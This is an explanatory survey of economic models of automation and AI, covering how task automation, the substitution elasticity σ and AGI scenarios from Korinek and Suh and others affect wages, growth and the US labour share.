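With σ at ½ and firms automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, machines have to improve by 2 per cent a year to keep labour's share constant when β is 0.5, but by only 0.2 per cent when β is 0.9. Faster improvement raises labour's share, and slower improvement lowers it. Aghion and colleagues considered the same balance and at first thought it would be an unlikely coincidence. They also mention a model by Gene Grossman and coauthors in which a similar balance is the best choice for the economy, which would make it less of an accident.

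### When automation lowers wages

Trammell and Korinek show that more capital never lowers the wage in a two-input production function with constant returns. Extra capital reduces the return on existing capital. Since payments to capital and labour add up to output, the income that existing capital loses goes to workers. Wages stagnate only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes. If σ is above one but finite, labour's share falls towards zero as capital accumulates, but wages rise without limit.

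Automation is different because it changes the production function. Korinek and Suh show that, with capital fixed and σ below one, wages first rise with automation and then fall. In the economy with three units of capital per worker and σ = ½, the wage is 1 when machines do no tasks, peaks at 2.25 when they do half, and returns to 1 when they can do three quarters. In another economy that Korinek and Suh plot, with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines reach 91 per cent.

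The position of the peak depends on σ. If machines do half of all tasks, slightly more automation raises wages only if capital per worker exceeds the following amounts, in units where a machine does as much of a task as a person:

| σ | Capital per worker needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | no amount is enough |

Workers therefore gain from automation more easily when tasks are hard to substitute for one another (a low σ), because more output from machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. A low σ lowers growth forecasts but helps wages, as long as people still perform scarce tasks.

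Better robots can lower wages even if the rest of the economy is Cobb-Douglas. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, capital can be either robots that produce goods without workers or equipment that helps workers. When robots become more productive, owners move capital out of equipment and into robots, so each worker has less equipment. If equipment's exponent is one third, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. With that exponent, wages grow only if workers' own productivity rises more than half as fast as that of robots.

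A small share of national income can still be a large amount of money. Trammell and Korinek point out that motor vehicles replaced horses for most work, but total real spending on horses has since fluctuated without approaching zero. We can't infer from this example what people will earn.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the computation a machine needs to do each one. Their tasks are much smaller than those in job descriptions. For example, teaching economics includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. At any date, machines can do all the tasks below some level of complexity and none above it. This level rises exponentially, as computing power has, so the speed of automation depends on how many tasks lie at each level.

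In one version, task complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution. Machines then take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year but never take over all of them. The fraction x is higher if computing power grows faster or if very complex tasks are rarer (the distribution has a thinner tail). In the other version, task complexity has an upper limit because human brains are limited, and machines take over the last task on a definite date.

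With the Pareto distribution, wages depend on how x compares with the growth rate of capital. G is the growth rate of an economy in which machines do everything, and it is also the fastest growth that capital can sustain. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, G is 18 per cent a year and σ is ½.

| Automation rate x | With these parameters | Long-run wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to (1−σ)G | up to 9% | x/(1−σ) | settles at a constant |
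| Between (1−σ)G and G | 9% to 18% | (G−x)/σ | falls to zero |
| Above G | above 18% | none, after a collapse | falls to zero |

In the middle row, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share has to go to zero, as the proof in the paper's appendix also implies. The published proposition gives a share of one, which must be a mistake.

When the automation rate, x, is below 9 per cent, raising it makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but capital grows too slowly to match automation, so each increase in x slows wage growth. Above 18 per cent, firms can automate more tasks than they have machines for. People and machines then do the same work, and the wage falls to the return on a machine.

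The elasticity σ affects how fast wages grow, but the automation rate at which they collapse is G whatever σ is. G depends on how fast people can build capital. With the investment rate of 25 per cent and the lower depreciation used earlier, G was 7.5 per cent, so the two boundaries are 3.75 and 7.5 per cent. The 1.7 per cent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business is well below both. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry, at 4.2 per cent, wages would grow by 6.6 per cent a year while labour's share went to zero.

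An early abstract of Korinek and Suh's paper says that wages may rise forever if the tail is thick enough. They later restated the condition as automation being slow enough, which is clearer because even a thick tail doesn't keep wages rising if computing power grows fast enough. With G at 18 per cent and computing power doubling every two years, wages keep growing as long as each doubling automates less than 30 per cent of the remaining tasks. If computing power doubles every ten months, the limit is 14 per cent.

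Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and a labour share of 66 per cent. They take their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, forever | grow at about 2% a year, like output |
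| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks within a few years, then a long tail | collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek attributes the differences between these scenarios to how complex the tasks are and how fast AI improves. All four use the same production function with the same σ.

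With the paper's parameters, the wage starts at 1.40 and falls to 0.50 in the two AGI scenarios, a drop of 64 per cent. Korinek and Suh prove that no amount of saving can prevent this once machines do everything, because an extra machine then no longer makes a worker more valuable. But they hold general productivity constant. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year after the fall, wages would return to their old level in about 52 years, or sooner if automated research sped up productivity growth.

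The size of the drop is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek object that we can't infer from past data how productive a person will be when machines can do the same work. In the data, a few people's worth of effort on very important tasks looks the same as many people's worth on less important ones. At σ = ½, doubling the weight on human tasks and adjusting workers' productivity to fit the same history quadruples the predicted wage after full automation. Workers in the AGI scenarios would then end up better off than they started. The decline from the peak is a more reliable prediction than the final level.

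A government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation. In the baseline scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth starts to slow automation in year 14, and wages then grow exponentially. The lost output is small at first, but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add minerals with a 10 per cent share of income to the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, even though some tasks always remain for people. This happens because minerals slow capital accumulation, so automation outpaces it. The result again assumes that general productivity does not improve.

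### Fast growth with a stable share

Fast growth need not reduce labour's share. In the Cobb-Douglas economy that reached a singularity with half of its tasks automated, workers receive half of all income until the date of the singularity. Wages therefore go to infinity along with output. Korinek and Suh prove that wages also go to infinity in a version where automation continues.

Labour's share is also stable in Trammell and Korinek's economy where machines build all new machines but consumer goods still need workers. Workers receive a fraction 1−α of spending on consumer goods, however fast that spending grows. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on σ being exactly one in the consumer sector.

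Labour's share can stay constant while growth accelerates, even when σ is below one. The share formula implies that this happens if β/(1−β) grows (1−σ) times as fast as capital per worker. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates at exactly this pace for 150 years while general productivity improves by 2 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises throughout, because it equals productivity growth plus β times the growth of capital, and β is increasing. They call the condition a knife edge because slightly slower or faster automation would change the share.

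The table compares the main cases.

| Form | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, constant exponents | steady, or explosive with enough automated research | constant | grow with output per worker |
| CES, σ below 1, more capital only | fades | rises towards 100% | approach a ceiling |
| CES, σ above 1, enough saving | continues from capital alone | falls to zero | rise |
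| Perfect substitutes, enough saving | continues from capital alone | falls to zero | stagnate |
| Tasks, σ below 1, slow steady automation | steady | settles at a constant | grow with output per worker |
| Tasks, σ below 1, automation faster than capital | approaches the AK rate | falls to zero | collapse, then stagnate |

In the last four rows, productivity changes only through automation. Restrepo's economy, in which labour's share vanishes as compute grows, belongs with the cases of perfect substitutes. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share goes to zero, about 36 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on what happens to the last few tasks.

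### The American labour share

In the United States, employees' pay and benefits are about half of gross domestic income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes both figures in the national accounts.

This fraction differs somewhat from the labour share in the models. It leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to include in its labour share for businesses. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on production and the depreciation of capital. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a boom in data centres can raise depreciation. If depreciation rose from 16 to 18 per cent of gross income, workers' share of gross income would fall from 50.4 to 49.2 per cent, even if they still received 60 per cent of the income left after depreciation.

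A more serious problem is that every form can explain a small fall. Suppose labour's share dropped by one percentage point, from 51 to 50 per cent. Each of the following would be enough:

| Production function | Change that explains the fall |
|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | capital's exponent rises by one point |
| CES, σ = 1.25 | effective capital per worker rises by 22% |
| Tasks, σ = 0.5, 5% more capital per worker | β rises from 50% to 51.1% |
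| Tasks, σ = 0.3, 5% more capital per worker | β rises from 50% to 51.2% |

No official series measures β, and the estimates Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT are too rough to detect a change of one point. Higher profits could also explain the whole fall. If firms raised their prices by 2 per cent relative to costs, labour's share would drop by the same one point in a Cobb-Douglas economy with no automation.

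Some of capital's gain may also be temporary. Korinek and Suh consider a case where AI becomes able to do many tasks at once but there are too few chips to do them. Chips earn very high returns at first. As firms build more chips, these returns fall to those of other capital. Wages also fall until machines have taken over all the newly automatable tasks, and then start to rise again. A high capital share during a chip shortage could therefore be followed by either a further fall in wages or a recovery.

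Even a longer series might not settle the matter. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that alternates between thirty years of automation and thirty years without it. At one point it has a high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in the years before they wrote. They could make capital's share rise or fall after that point by changing the parameters.

Industry data would be more informative if they separated new automation from cheaper machines. In an industry where machines became cheaper but took over no new tasks, labour's share should rise if σ is below one and fall if it is above one.
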